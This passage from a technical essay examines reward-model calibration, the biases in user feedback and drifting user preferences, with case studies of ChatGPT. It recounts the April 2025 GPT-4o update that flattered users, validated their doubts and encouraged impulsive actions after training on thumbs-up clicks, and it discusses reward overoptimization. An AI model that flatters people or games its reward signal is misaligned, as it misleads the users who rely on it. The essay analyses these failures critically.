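where O is the over-valued model and R is a reference model. If O's rating is 100 points lower, it should win 36% of the time. The researchers find the offset that, when added to all of O's scores, makes its average win rate match. If the reward model had given O an 80% chance in every comparison, the offset would be about −2. They then relabel the comparisons, with O losing those it had led by less than 2 points, and retrain the reward model on the result.

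This makes an intercept useful again, because the offset depends on which model wrote the response, wherever the response appears. For the reward model with the largest bias, accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, and on its chat questions from 68.7% to 73.9%. Retraining on uncorrected labels raised overall accuracy only to 70.0%. A reward model with little initial bias got slightly worse (66.3% to 66.0%), much as clinical models did when analysts updated them unnecessarily.

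The correction treats all of O's responses alike, though the reward model may score only some of them too high. It also requires enough public votes to rate the language model, which a policy halfway through training won't have.

### Updating the reward model during training

The most direct solution is to collect new responses and choices between them as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated this cycle several times, using a gold reward model instead of people. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after the third. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimization.

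The method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model far more often, after every 64 choices. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. One hundred small networks attached to the reward model estimate which response people would prefer in each possible pair, and the system requests a choice between the pair on which the estimates vary most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the resulting policy matched one trained on 200,000 choices between the original policy's responses.

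Earlier online methods often made good progress and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. They project a thousandfold reduction in labels at a million choices, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

A company using this method would need a steady supply of human choices. In the experiments, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated those choices. It followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and its preferences never changed, so real people would probably be harder to learn from. The experiments measured how often the policy won but didn't report the reward model's calibration. Checking calibration would require a separate random sample, because the system deliberately selects unusual pairs for comparison.

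Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, try to avoid using any new labels. They add a component that predicts the reward model's average score for each prompt. A response that scores well above this average becomes a good example, one that scores well below it becomes a bad example, and the reward model trains on both. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% after further training on old preference data. Accuracy fell below 70% when the researchers replaced the predicted average with the plain mean score of the sampled responses.

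These updates contain no new information about what people want, and they could make overconfidence worse. If the reward model gives a response a 60% chance of beating a typical one, the update treats it as definitely better and raises its score. The next prediction will be above 60%, even though no one has provided a new judgment. Wang and colleagues discard near-ties, which should help, but they report accuracy, not calibration. A company could re-estimate b from human comparisons after the update.

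### A calibrated judge of correctness

The best evidence that a reward model can stay calibrated during policy training comes from mathematics, where answers can be checked against an answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a 26-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They prompt it with the options in both orders and average the results, which removes the effect of position. They then fit an intercept and slope to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and keep both fixed while a much smaller policy trains.

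On the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the judge's ECE was 0.074. A second judge, with the same language model and calibration method, took its probabilities directly from the model's next-word predictions and had an ECE of 0.141. The first judge's average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign of overoptimization. But training lasted only 100 steps, and a longer run would have been a harder test.

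Better calibration didn't clearly produce a better policy. On a standard mathematics test, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the better-calibrated judge and to 75.5% with the less calibrated one. The difference between the judges could be due to chance. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%. One reason is that GRPO subtracts the average score for each problem, so any error shared by all the answers to a problem cancels out. In 57% of groups, the policy's answers were all correct or all incorrect, which left little to learn from either judge.

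The calibration failed when the researchers trained a policy only on problems that it usually got wrong. The judge gave an average probability of 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. It still ranked answers well, with an AUC of 0.89. The researchers propose refitting on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. Because this judge scores single answers, a new intercept can correct the average. The intercept would need to fall by about 0.64, and by the formula from the lung transplant section, 100 labels would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.27. That many labels would be enough to remove most of the error, though the judge's average might still be 14% or 21% when the true rate is 17%.

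Recalibration helped less with code. With the intercept and slope fitted on mathematics, the ECE on code was 0.142, and refitting on 100 labelled programs lowered it only to 0.090. The judge reads the code without running it, so it can miss a bug that only a test would reveal. Questions of taste have no answer key, so a company would have to pay people for the labels.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest a way to detect when a new policy has broken an automatic judge's calibration. They calibrate the judge on a small labelled sample, then label a few responses from each new policy and check whether the judge's scores are still right on average. In a test with five policies and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, an adversarial policy failed the check. They report no estimate of absolute quality for a policy that fails.

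## ChatGPT: learning from the feedback users choose to give

The language model that simulated people's choices in Asghari and colleagues' experiments answered every comparison it received, but ChatGPT users choose whether to give feedback. They can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, switch to another model, or appeal against a decision about their account. OpenAI therefore gets these labels only from people who had a reason to act. ChatGPT's users and their requests also keep changing.

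### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. By then, about 10% of the world's adults were using it. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Around 80% of weekly users had typically masculine first names in the first few months, but by June 2025 typically feminine names were more common.

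The topics also changed quickly. According to a summary of the same study in eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages within a year, technical help fell from 12% to 5%, and requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. An auditor still testing a reward model on the old mix at the end of that year would have given technical questions 2.4 times their actual share of messages.

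The changes continued in 2026. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Six months after signing up, individual users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 are sending a growing share of messages in almost every country, with increases of more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. Requests involving images and other media reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April.

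These figures leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the age figures cover only users who stated their age. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that technical work is moving to coding agents. Programmers may be losing interest or just moving to another product, but a reward model's inputs change in either case.

All this is evidence of a case-mix shift, but it doesn't show whether there was also a conditional shift, in which the same person would now choose differently between the same two answers. Finding that out would require repeating old comparisons with new users.

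OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were asking ChatGPT for advice on very personal matters more often than they had a year earlier. This change mattered especially for what happened in April 2025. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at only 1.9% of messages, though some personal questions may count as practical guidance instead. With 2.5 billion messages a day, even 1.9% is almost 50 million.

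### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after its launch. For each update, it trained the model further by reinforcement learning, combining several reward signals. These covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them.

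The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included fresher training data and changes to how the model uses memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

In the usual pre-release checks, the combined model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI had discussed that risk for GPT-4o before, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The company decided to release the model based on the good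 evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

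The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of data as the new reward. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two responses, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them even if it hasn't become more helpful, so the test could confirm that training had worked but not that the reward was a good target.

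The reason the problem became obvious within three days of release is less clear. OpenAI says it was watching usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but does not say which of them revealed the problem. Complaints in users' own words may have mattered more than clicks. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, thanks everyone who had "spoken up".

### OpenAI's explanation

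According to the first account, the problem was too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the more specific second account, published on 2 May, the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

This could happen even if the primary signal had no fault. In an invented example, a user asks about a plan to quit a job and live off a hobby. A candid response scores 2.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering response scores 1.0 and 2.0, respectively.

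| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 1.50 |

Once the primary signal's weight falls below 60%, training favours flattery. Each signal's scores stay the same throughout, so an auditor who checked each signal's calibration separately would see no change. This would also explain why changes that looked harmless individually caused trouble in combination. If two extra signals each take 25% of the weight and both slightly favour agreement, neither alone may be enough to reverse the ranking.

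OpenAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The company calls it an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI doesn't describe the primary signal, give any of the weights, or report an experiment that removed one change at a time. It says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. The thumbs data are a likely cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem they account for.

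It is also unclear from the account what was wrong with the thumbs data. The users who clicked may have liked flattery more than those who didn't, in which case a representative sample would have rated the flattering model lower. Or most users may have liked flattery when they read it, even though it was bad for them. Recalibration couldn't have fixed that, because even a perfectly calibrated predictor of thumbs-ups would have rewarded sycophancy. The predictor would have needed a different target, such as whether the user was still glad of the advice a month later.

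### Who clicks the buttons

There is little public evidence on who gives feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. The most common form of feedback was clicking thumbs up or down, which 76% of respondents had done. 63% had rated a regenerated response against the original, and 29% had written comments. Daily users were more likely than others to click thumbs, though the association was modest. Among those who wrote comments, concern about social or ethical matters was the least common of the listed motives.

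The survey can't show what share of all users give feedback, because the researchers set out to recruit people who had done so. Most respondents were men, and over three-quarters were under 35, so they resemble ChatGPT's early users more than its present ones. Among the 78 respondents who reported giving none of these kinds of feedback, the most common reason was not knowing they could.

Frequent users also have more chances to rate responses. If everyone rated one response in a hundred, someone who read 20 responses a day would still supply 20 times as many ratings as someone who read one. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn mostly from heavy users.

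Strength of feeling probably distorts the data too, because people who feel flattered or stung are more likely to click than people who are merely satisfied or unimpressed. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people find a candid assessment of their business plan useful, while 600 of another 1,000 find a flattering one useful. The flattering assessment could still get more positive ratings.

| | Candid assessment | Flattering assessment |
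|---|---|---|
| Pleased users | 700 | 600 |
| Share of them who click | 2% | 6% |
| Thumbs-ups | 14 | 36 |
| Displeased users | 300 | 400 |
| Share of them who click | 6% | 2% |
| Thumbs-downs | 18 | 8 |
| Thumbs-ups as a share of clicks | 44% | 82% |

The candid assessment pleased more people but has a much worse rating. If OpenAI knew the click rates, it could correct for them by dividing 14 by 2% to get the 700 pleased users. Some hospital monitors make a similar correction when they give extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. But OpenAI can't work out the click rates from the clicks alone, and more clicks of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong answer. It would have to ask a sample of silent users what they thought.

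### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. This is probably the most important change, since it gives testers' doubts, which were overruled in April, formal weight in release decisions. The company promised to value hands-on testing more, to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

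Some updates will also go first to volunteers who want to comment on them. These volunteers may give more detailed criticism, but they are a self-selected group too, and people who enjoy testing new models may not resemble people who ask for advice about a divorce.

OpenAI also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This addresses the main problem in its first explanation, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click because the company must wait for answers, and users who leave in the meantime may never give one. If it surveys only people who are still using ChatGPT after six months, it will miss those who left because the advice was bad. EuroSCORE II's developers had the same problem with missing data on deaths within 90 days. In its two accounts, OpenAI doesn't explain how it would handle missing answers or how much weight it would give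 long-term satisfaction.

The company also planned to offer several default personalities, since one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. This could satisfy people who disagree about tone, but it wouldn't settle whether ChatGPT should flatter someone who has chosen a supportive personality.

### A router that learned from switches

The GPT-5 router, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, learned from a different kind of voluntary feedback. When OpenAI introduced the router in August 2025, it said in the system card that the router would keep learning after release, partly from when users switched models.

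A switch is informative if the user notices that the first answer was poor. Suppose the router sends 1,000 hard questions to the fast model, which gets 300 of them wrong. If users notice 100 of the errors and half of those users switch to the reasoning model, the router records 50 switches, a switch rate of 5% compared with an error rate of 30%. Checking the answers directly finds the remaining errors in mathematics or code, but not in advice on how to word an apology.

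Users also have to be able to switch. Fortune's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) describes the complaints after GPT-5's launch. Some users found the routing opaque and unreliable, and older models such as GPT-4o had disappeared without warning. Some suspected OpenAI of steering expensive questions to cheaper models. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

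That gave dissatisfied users a better product but probably gave the router worse data. Someone who distrusts the router can now select Thinking for everything, so the router no longer makes decisions for that person or receives their corrections. The people who stay on Auto are more likely to be content with it. If switches become rarer as a result, the router will seem to have improved even if its choices haven't changed.

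OpenAI later removed the router for the hundreds of millions of people on its free and $5 plans and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites WIRED. If the router kept learning after that, it was learning from people on more expensive plans, who may ask different questions and be more or less patient. A router trained on their feedback could be poorly calibrated if OpenAI brought it back for everyone.

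### Guessing users' ages

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to predict whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists inputs including the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play for accounts predicted to belong to under-18s, and it also applies the safer settings when the prediction is uncertain. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed these accounts in a version called ChatGPT for Teens (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

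An adult who ends up there by mistake can appeal by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages and passes the result to OpenAI. A minor whom the model takes for an adult has little reason to complain, and OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, says that accounts already identified as 18 or older don't get the option to verify their age. The process therefore produces much more evidence of adults mistaken for minors than of minors mistaken for adults.

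Even the appeals miss some of the adults who are misclassified as teens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, some of whom objected to being asked for a selfie. One said they would rather cancel their subscription and delete their account. Adults who care about privacy will be underrepresented among those who appeal, as will adults who never notice the restrictions.

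The only published error rate seems to come from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays its finding that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million people. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* takes the figure from the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

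Nobody appears to have published a rate for the opposite error, treating adults as minors. That rate matters because ChatGPT has many more adult users than minors. If about 900 million adults use it each week, each percentage point of error puts 9 million of them in the teen version. A system could also miss very few minors by treating nearly everyone as a minor, so neither rate means much without the other.

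In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that test accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version over many days of repeated testing, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. These tests can't give an error rate because the accounts were not a random sample of minors. The accounts may also have been too new for age prediction to work. The institute found that parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and age prediction could also depend on a long history. But a 13-year-old with a new account would be in the same position as the testers.

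### Retraining on appeals alone

Selective labels are outcomes that a company observes only for some cases, depending on its model's decisions or its users' choices. Age appeals depend on both. OpenAI says it uses what it learns from deployment to refine age prediction, but it hasn't said how it uses appeals, so the following numbers are invented to show what could go wrong.

Suppose a company has labelled data on 10,000 accounts, of which 9,000 belong to adults and 1,000 to minors. It sorts the accounts into three patterns of use, estimates the share of minors in each, and restricts every account in a pattern where that share is above 50%. It then applies the model to 10,000 new accounts with the same mix. Half of the wrongly restricted adults appeal, and no minors do. The company adds the accounts with successful appeals to its original data, labelled as adults, and retrains the model.

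| Pattern of use | Minors | Adults | True share of minors | Successful appeals | Estimated share after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly homework | 600 | 200 | 75% | 100 | 67% |
| Mostly games | 280 | 220 | 56% | 110 | 46% |
| Everything else | 120 | 8,580 | 1.4% | 0 | 1.4% |

Before retraining, the model restricts the first two groups. It misses 120 minors, or 12%, and wrongly restricts 420 adults, or 4.7%. After retraining, the estimate for people who mostly talk about games is 46%, so the company lifts their restrictions. It now wrongly restricts only 200 adults in every 10,000 accounts, or 2.2%, but misses 400 minors, or 40%. The original model was perfectly calibrated and no user had changed, so the estimate moved only because the appeals counted some adults twice.

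The company would probably see this as progress, because appeals would fall from 210 to 100 in the next round. If it kept adding appeals to the data, the estimated share of minors in the homework group would drop from 67% to 60%, then 55%, then 50%. At 50%, the model would restrict nobody, so appeals would stop and all 1,000 minors would have the adult version.

Verification also changes which accounts the model scores, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its user has verified their age. In the example, 110 adults leave the games group this way, and minors then make up 72% of the accounts that remain. The retrained model's estimate of 46% is wrong even for the original group, and it is further off for the remaining accounts.

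Treating everyone who doesn't appeal as a minor would cause the opposite error. The company would count the 110 silent adults in the games group as minors and estimate that minors make up 78% of the group. If the true share later fell to 30% and half of the adults still appealed, the company would estimate 65% and keep restricting the whole group.

Neither method provides information about the 120 minors in the last row, because nobody in that group has restrictions to appeal. Parents who link their accounts to a child's could supply some labels, but their children may be unusually closely supervised. Randomly checking accounts that the model classifies as adult would provide better evidence. The check would still have to account for people who refuse to send a selfie, and a 15-year-old who wants to keep the adult version has a good reason to refuse.

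## Personalised assistants: tracking preferences that change

The changes described above are in ChatGPT's users as a group. A personalised assistant also has to predict what each user wants. It records each user's preferences, as notes in a memory or as numbers in a reward model, and that record can go out of date when the user changes their mind, even if the group's preferences stay the same.

### New users and changed minds

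Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 600 prefer short answers and 400 prefer long ones, and it has correctly recorded each user's preference. The table shows three things that might happen next.

| Change | Share who prefer short answers | Original users with a wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people who prefer long answers join | 50% | 0 |
| 100 users switch from short to long | 50% | 100 |
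| 200 users switch from short to long and 200 from long to short | 60% | 400 |

The average can fall from 60% to 50% either because new users join or because existing users change their minds, so we can't identify the cause from the average alone. If 400 users swap preferences, the average stays the same, but the assistant is now wrong about 40% of its users.

Some calibration measures also fail to detect the swap. Suppose the assistant assigns a 90% chance of choosing the short answer to everyone recorded as preferring short answers and 10% to everyone else, and both figures were right before the swap. Afterwards, the people recorded as preferring short answers choose them 63% of the time, and the others choose them 50% of the time. The predictions imply 580 short choices from 1,000 users, and 580 occur, so the observed-to-expected ratio is still 1. The calibration slope, however, falls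 from 1 to 0.12. Recalibrating would correct the probabilities on average, but only by making the predictions less certain for everyone, including the 600 users whose preferences never changed. To do better, the assistant has to identify the users whose preferences did change.

### How often people change their minds

There is little real data on how people's preferences change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned, picked six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again. For 17.5% of the 470 experiences that went ahead, between two and five of the ratings changed by at least three points.

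That figure rises to 45.7% with a two-point cutoff and falls to 6.6% with a four-point cutoff. It excludes events that participants cancelled or delayed, which could have shown how much people's ratings change without an event. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They rated everyday matters such as food, daily routine and attitudes to risk, not an assistant's answers.

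*PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with contributors to PRISM, a dataset of ratings of language models' responses, two years after they had written down how they wanted AI to behave. Their habits had changed, with the share using AI daily rising from 5.3% to 32.3%, but 92.0% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences.

These results are compatible if broad wishes last longer than specific tastes. Someone who asked for honest answers in 2023 probably still wants them, but may no longer like bullet points. People also find it easier to agree with their own old statements than to make the same choice twice. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that people's goals can shift substantially over months, and points out that most ways of training and evaluating language models ignore this.

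A more direct test would show people pairs of responses they had compared months earlier and ask them to choose again. It would also need to repeat some pairs after only a day or two, because people contradict themselves even when their preferences haven't changed. If someone has a steady 73% chance of preferring response A, two independent choices will disagree 39% of the time.

### Three ways to forget

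An assistant that learns from all of a user's past ratings will be slow to notice a change, so it has to forget something.

Two methods are familiar from the clinical models: a **sliding window** of recent ratings, and **discounting**, which gives each rating a weight of γ^age, with γ slightly below 1. Both discard evidence about every preference at the same rate. Suppose a user who used to like brief answers now wants detailed ones, but still wants them accurate and polite. Cutting the window from 50 ratings to 10 removes the outdated evidence about length. It also makes the standard errors for accuracy and politeness about 2.2 times as large, even though those preferences haven't changed.

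**Selective forgetting** reduces the assistant's confidence only in the features where its predictions have started to fail. If a model uses 128 features and a change affects five of them, forgetting uniformly adds about 25 times as much total uncertainty as forgetting selectively, for the same effect on those five.

### Weighting choices by age

Discounting came to language models with non-stationary DPO, which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, first released in 2024. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. For a prompt where people chose response A over response B, it computes

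h = τ × [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model and τ is a constant. The value of h rises as training makes A more likely relative to B. Ordinary DPO minimises the sum of −log sigmoid(h) over all comparisons. The non-stationary version multiplies each term by a weight:

loss = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log sigmoid(h)).

Here t is the time of the choice and T is the present. With γ at 0.95, a choice made 14 time steps ago counts about half as much as a new one, and a choice made 50 steps ago counts about 8% as much.

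To simulate drift, Son and colleagues labelled comparisons with one reward model up to a certain date and a different one afterwards. When the switch came late and the reward models disagreed on most comparisons, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences, and its accuracy on the new ones was up to 20 points lower than that of weighted DPO. In another experiment, they gradually shifted from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Weighted DPO was over 60% accurate, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Putting the date in the prompt barely helped, and the weighting did no harm when preferences didn't change.

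In one set of experiments, the researchers set γ using the date of the switch, which a company wouldn't know in advance. This may not have mattered much, since performance was fairly stable across a range of γ values in a smaller synthetic test. In the same test, a sliding window ended up about as accurate as discounting but needed more training.

The method also learns one set of preferences for all users. It could follow a general shift from short answers to long ones, but it would miss the changes among the 400 users who swapped preferences, because users would still choose short answers in 58% of recent comparisons.

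### PEARL: forgetting only what went wrong

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses changes in an individual user's preferences. Several language models answer the same prompt, and a small neural network predicts how the user would rate each answer from 0 to 1. The system shows the user one answer and receives a rating for that answer only. A greedy system, which always shows the answer with the highest predicted rating, may never detect that the user would now prefer one of the others.

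PEARL works as follows:

1. It keeps a running average of each user's prediction error, ε. After each rating, the new ε is 0.3 times the old one plus 0.7 times the latest error.
2. It shows the answer with the highest value of (predicted rating + 4 × ε × σ), where σ is the model's uncertainty about that answer. A high ε therefore leads to more exploration.
3. If the latest error exceeds the user's running average, it raises the model's uncertainty about the features behind that error.

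Suppose ε is 0.05 for some user. Answer A has a predicted rating of 0.80 and a σ of 0.05, and answer B has 0.70 and 0.15. A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.73, so the system chooses A. Then the user's tastes change, and the next prediction is off by 0.6. That one rating raises ε to 0.435. If the same choice came up again, B would score 0.96 and A 0.89, so the system would choose B and learn whether this user now likes answers of that kind.

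The third step is the selective forgetting. The network summarises each combination of user and answer as a list of 128 numbers, g, and calculates the uncertainty as

σ = √(gᵀA⁻¹g).

The matrix A records how much data the model has seen in each direction of g. Normally A⁻¹ can only shrink as ratings arrive, so a model that was once sure of something stays sure. After a surprising error, PEARL makes the update

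A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + 0.01 × error² × ggᵀ,

which increases uncertainty along g and leaves unrelated directions alone. A cap stops the uncertainty from exceeding its level before the model had seen any data.

### Results on PRISM

The PRISM dataset contains 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, but no record of anyone changing their mind, so Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy simulated the drift. After training the network, they inverted some users' ratings, so that each person's favourite answer became their least favourite. The table gives average ratings when they did this to half the users.

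| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No updates after the change | 0.541 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 | 0.560 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Greedy, with updates | 0.601 |
| Fixed rate of exploration | 0.610 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Exploration scaled to each user's error | 0.616 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Best answer every time | 0.875 |

PEARL beat greedy selection by 4.0 points, and selective forgetting accounted for 2.5 of those points. Updating the model at all made a larger difference, 6.0 points. When the researchers inverted the preferences of three-quarters of the users, the model without updates scored 0.480, clearly worse than random choice (0.537). With no inversions, PEARL (0.681) and greedy selection (0.684) performed about equally.

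The comparison with uniform forgetting is probably too favourable to PEARL. A window of 1,000 interactions shared among 1,500 users holds an average of less than one interaction per user, and discounting at 0.99 keeps the equivalent of about 100 interactions in total. A separate window for each user would have been a fairer baseline, though it might also have performed poorly with so few ratings per person.

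The model without updates had an expected calibration error (ECE), calculated here from predicted and actual ratings, of 0.37 when half the users had their preferences inverted and 0.42 when three-quarters did. The error was high because the model kept predicting ratings near the top of the scale while actual ratings averaged about 0.55. The models that kept learning stayed below 0.03.

Part of that success may come from memorisation. After filtering, each user had only about 3.3 interactions, and the system went through the same data ten times. The researchers measured ECE at the end, when the model could already have seen many of the same ratings. Greedy selection was almost as well calibrated as PEARL (0.011 to 0.014, against 0.008 to 0.011), despite choosing worse answers. ECE covers only the answers the system showed, so a system can predict the ratings of those answers accurately and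 still miss others that the user would have preferred.

The repeated passes also matter for the main result, since a real user won't rate the same answers ten times while the assistant adapts. On the first pass, greedy selection beat PEARL by 1.3 points when a quarter of the users had their preferences inverted, and PEARL had no significant lead when half did. PEARL led from the start only when three-quarters of the users had changed.

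### What inverted ratings leave untested

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue for selective forgetting because people usually change some preferences and keep others. But the experiment simulates change by inverting a user's ratings, which reverses every preference at once, so someone who liked accurate, detailed answers now prefers inaccurate, brief ones. It therefore doesn't test the method on the kind of change it is meant to handle, such as when a user starts to prefer brief answers but still wants accurate ones.

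Inversion also produces large errors, which are easy to notice, whereas real changes may be smaller than the ordinary variation in a person's ratings. PEARL gives 70% of the weight to the latest error, so a single rating made in a bad mood looks like the start of a change, though the effect fades within a few interactions. PEARL raised its uncertainty after about 40% of interactions. A version that did so after every interaction scored 0.637, only slightly below PEARL, so the test for a surprising error added little.

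Selective forgetting helped less in a simulation where preferences changed more gradually. The researchers gradually reversed three-quarters of users' ratings over three passes and then held them steady. PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of greedy selection, but only 0.2 points ahead of the version that explored without selective forgetting. *PREFER* (2026), which personalises summaries of product reviews, also simulated a gradual change, and its estimates followed the user's new preference with a lag.

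The simulated users never return to an old preference or want different things at work and at home. The assistant also doesn't affect what they want, although *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

PEARL also relies on numerical ratings, whereas most feedback is a click or a choice between two answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simple transformer that infers a new person's tastes from choices alone can stay wrong no matter how many choices it is given. Including the time the person took to decide helps, because quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences. The proof covers only one simplified design, so it doesn't rule out learning from choices in general.

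### Guessing a change from what users say

Before they rate anything, people often give clues that their preferences have changed. A user who liked philosophical discussion might mention a promotion to chief executive and from then on want quick, practical advice. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to test whether language models detect such changes. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes changed because of life events. The conversation about the event doesn't mention the new preference. The model then chooses which of five answers the user would like best. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong answers fits the old preference.

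The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the 4,245 questions right, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history, which removed any question with an obvious answer.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but average accuracy differed by only 2.7 points (25.1% against 27.9%), so most of the difficulty had nothing to do with change. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated answer 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. Almost all of that excess came from conversations written by OpenAI's o3, one of the three generating models, where the rate was 38.2%, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two. The accuracy gap is stronger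 evidence that change had an effect, because it was similar for all three.

In a smaller experiment on 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. This experiment shows more clearly where models fail.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
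| Relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

The models often failed to work out what the event implied. Removing every other conversation didn't help, so the problem wasn't finding the right one. When three human annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions.

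The last row is discouraging for assistants that rely on written memories. The researchers told the models to record any changed preference and the reason for it, but the notes still lost information. Searching the history was no better. Keyword search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences by ten points, because a conversation about a new job shares few words with a later request for encouragement.

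An assistant that always assumed a change would also make mistakes. Li and colleagues estimate that fewer than one event in five changes people's preferences substantially, so the new chief executive may well still enjoy philosophy. After the promotion, a well-calibrated assistant would treat a change as more likely than before, but not as certain. HorizonBench requires a single answer, so it can't show whether models do this.

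### Learning from corrections

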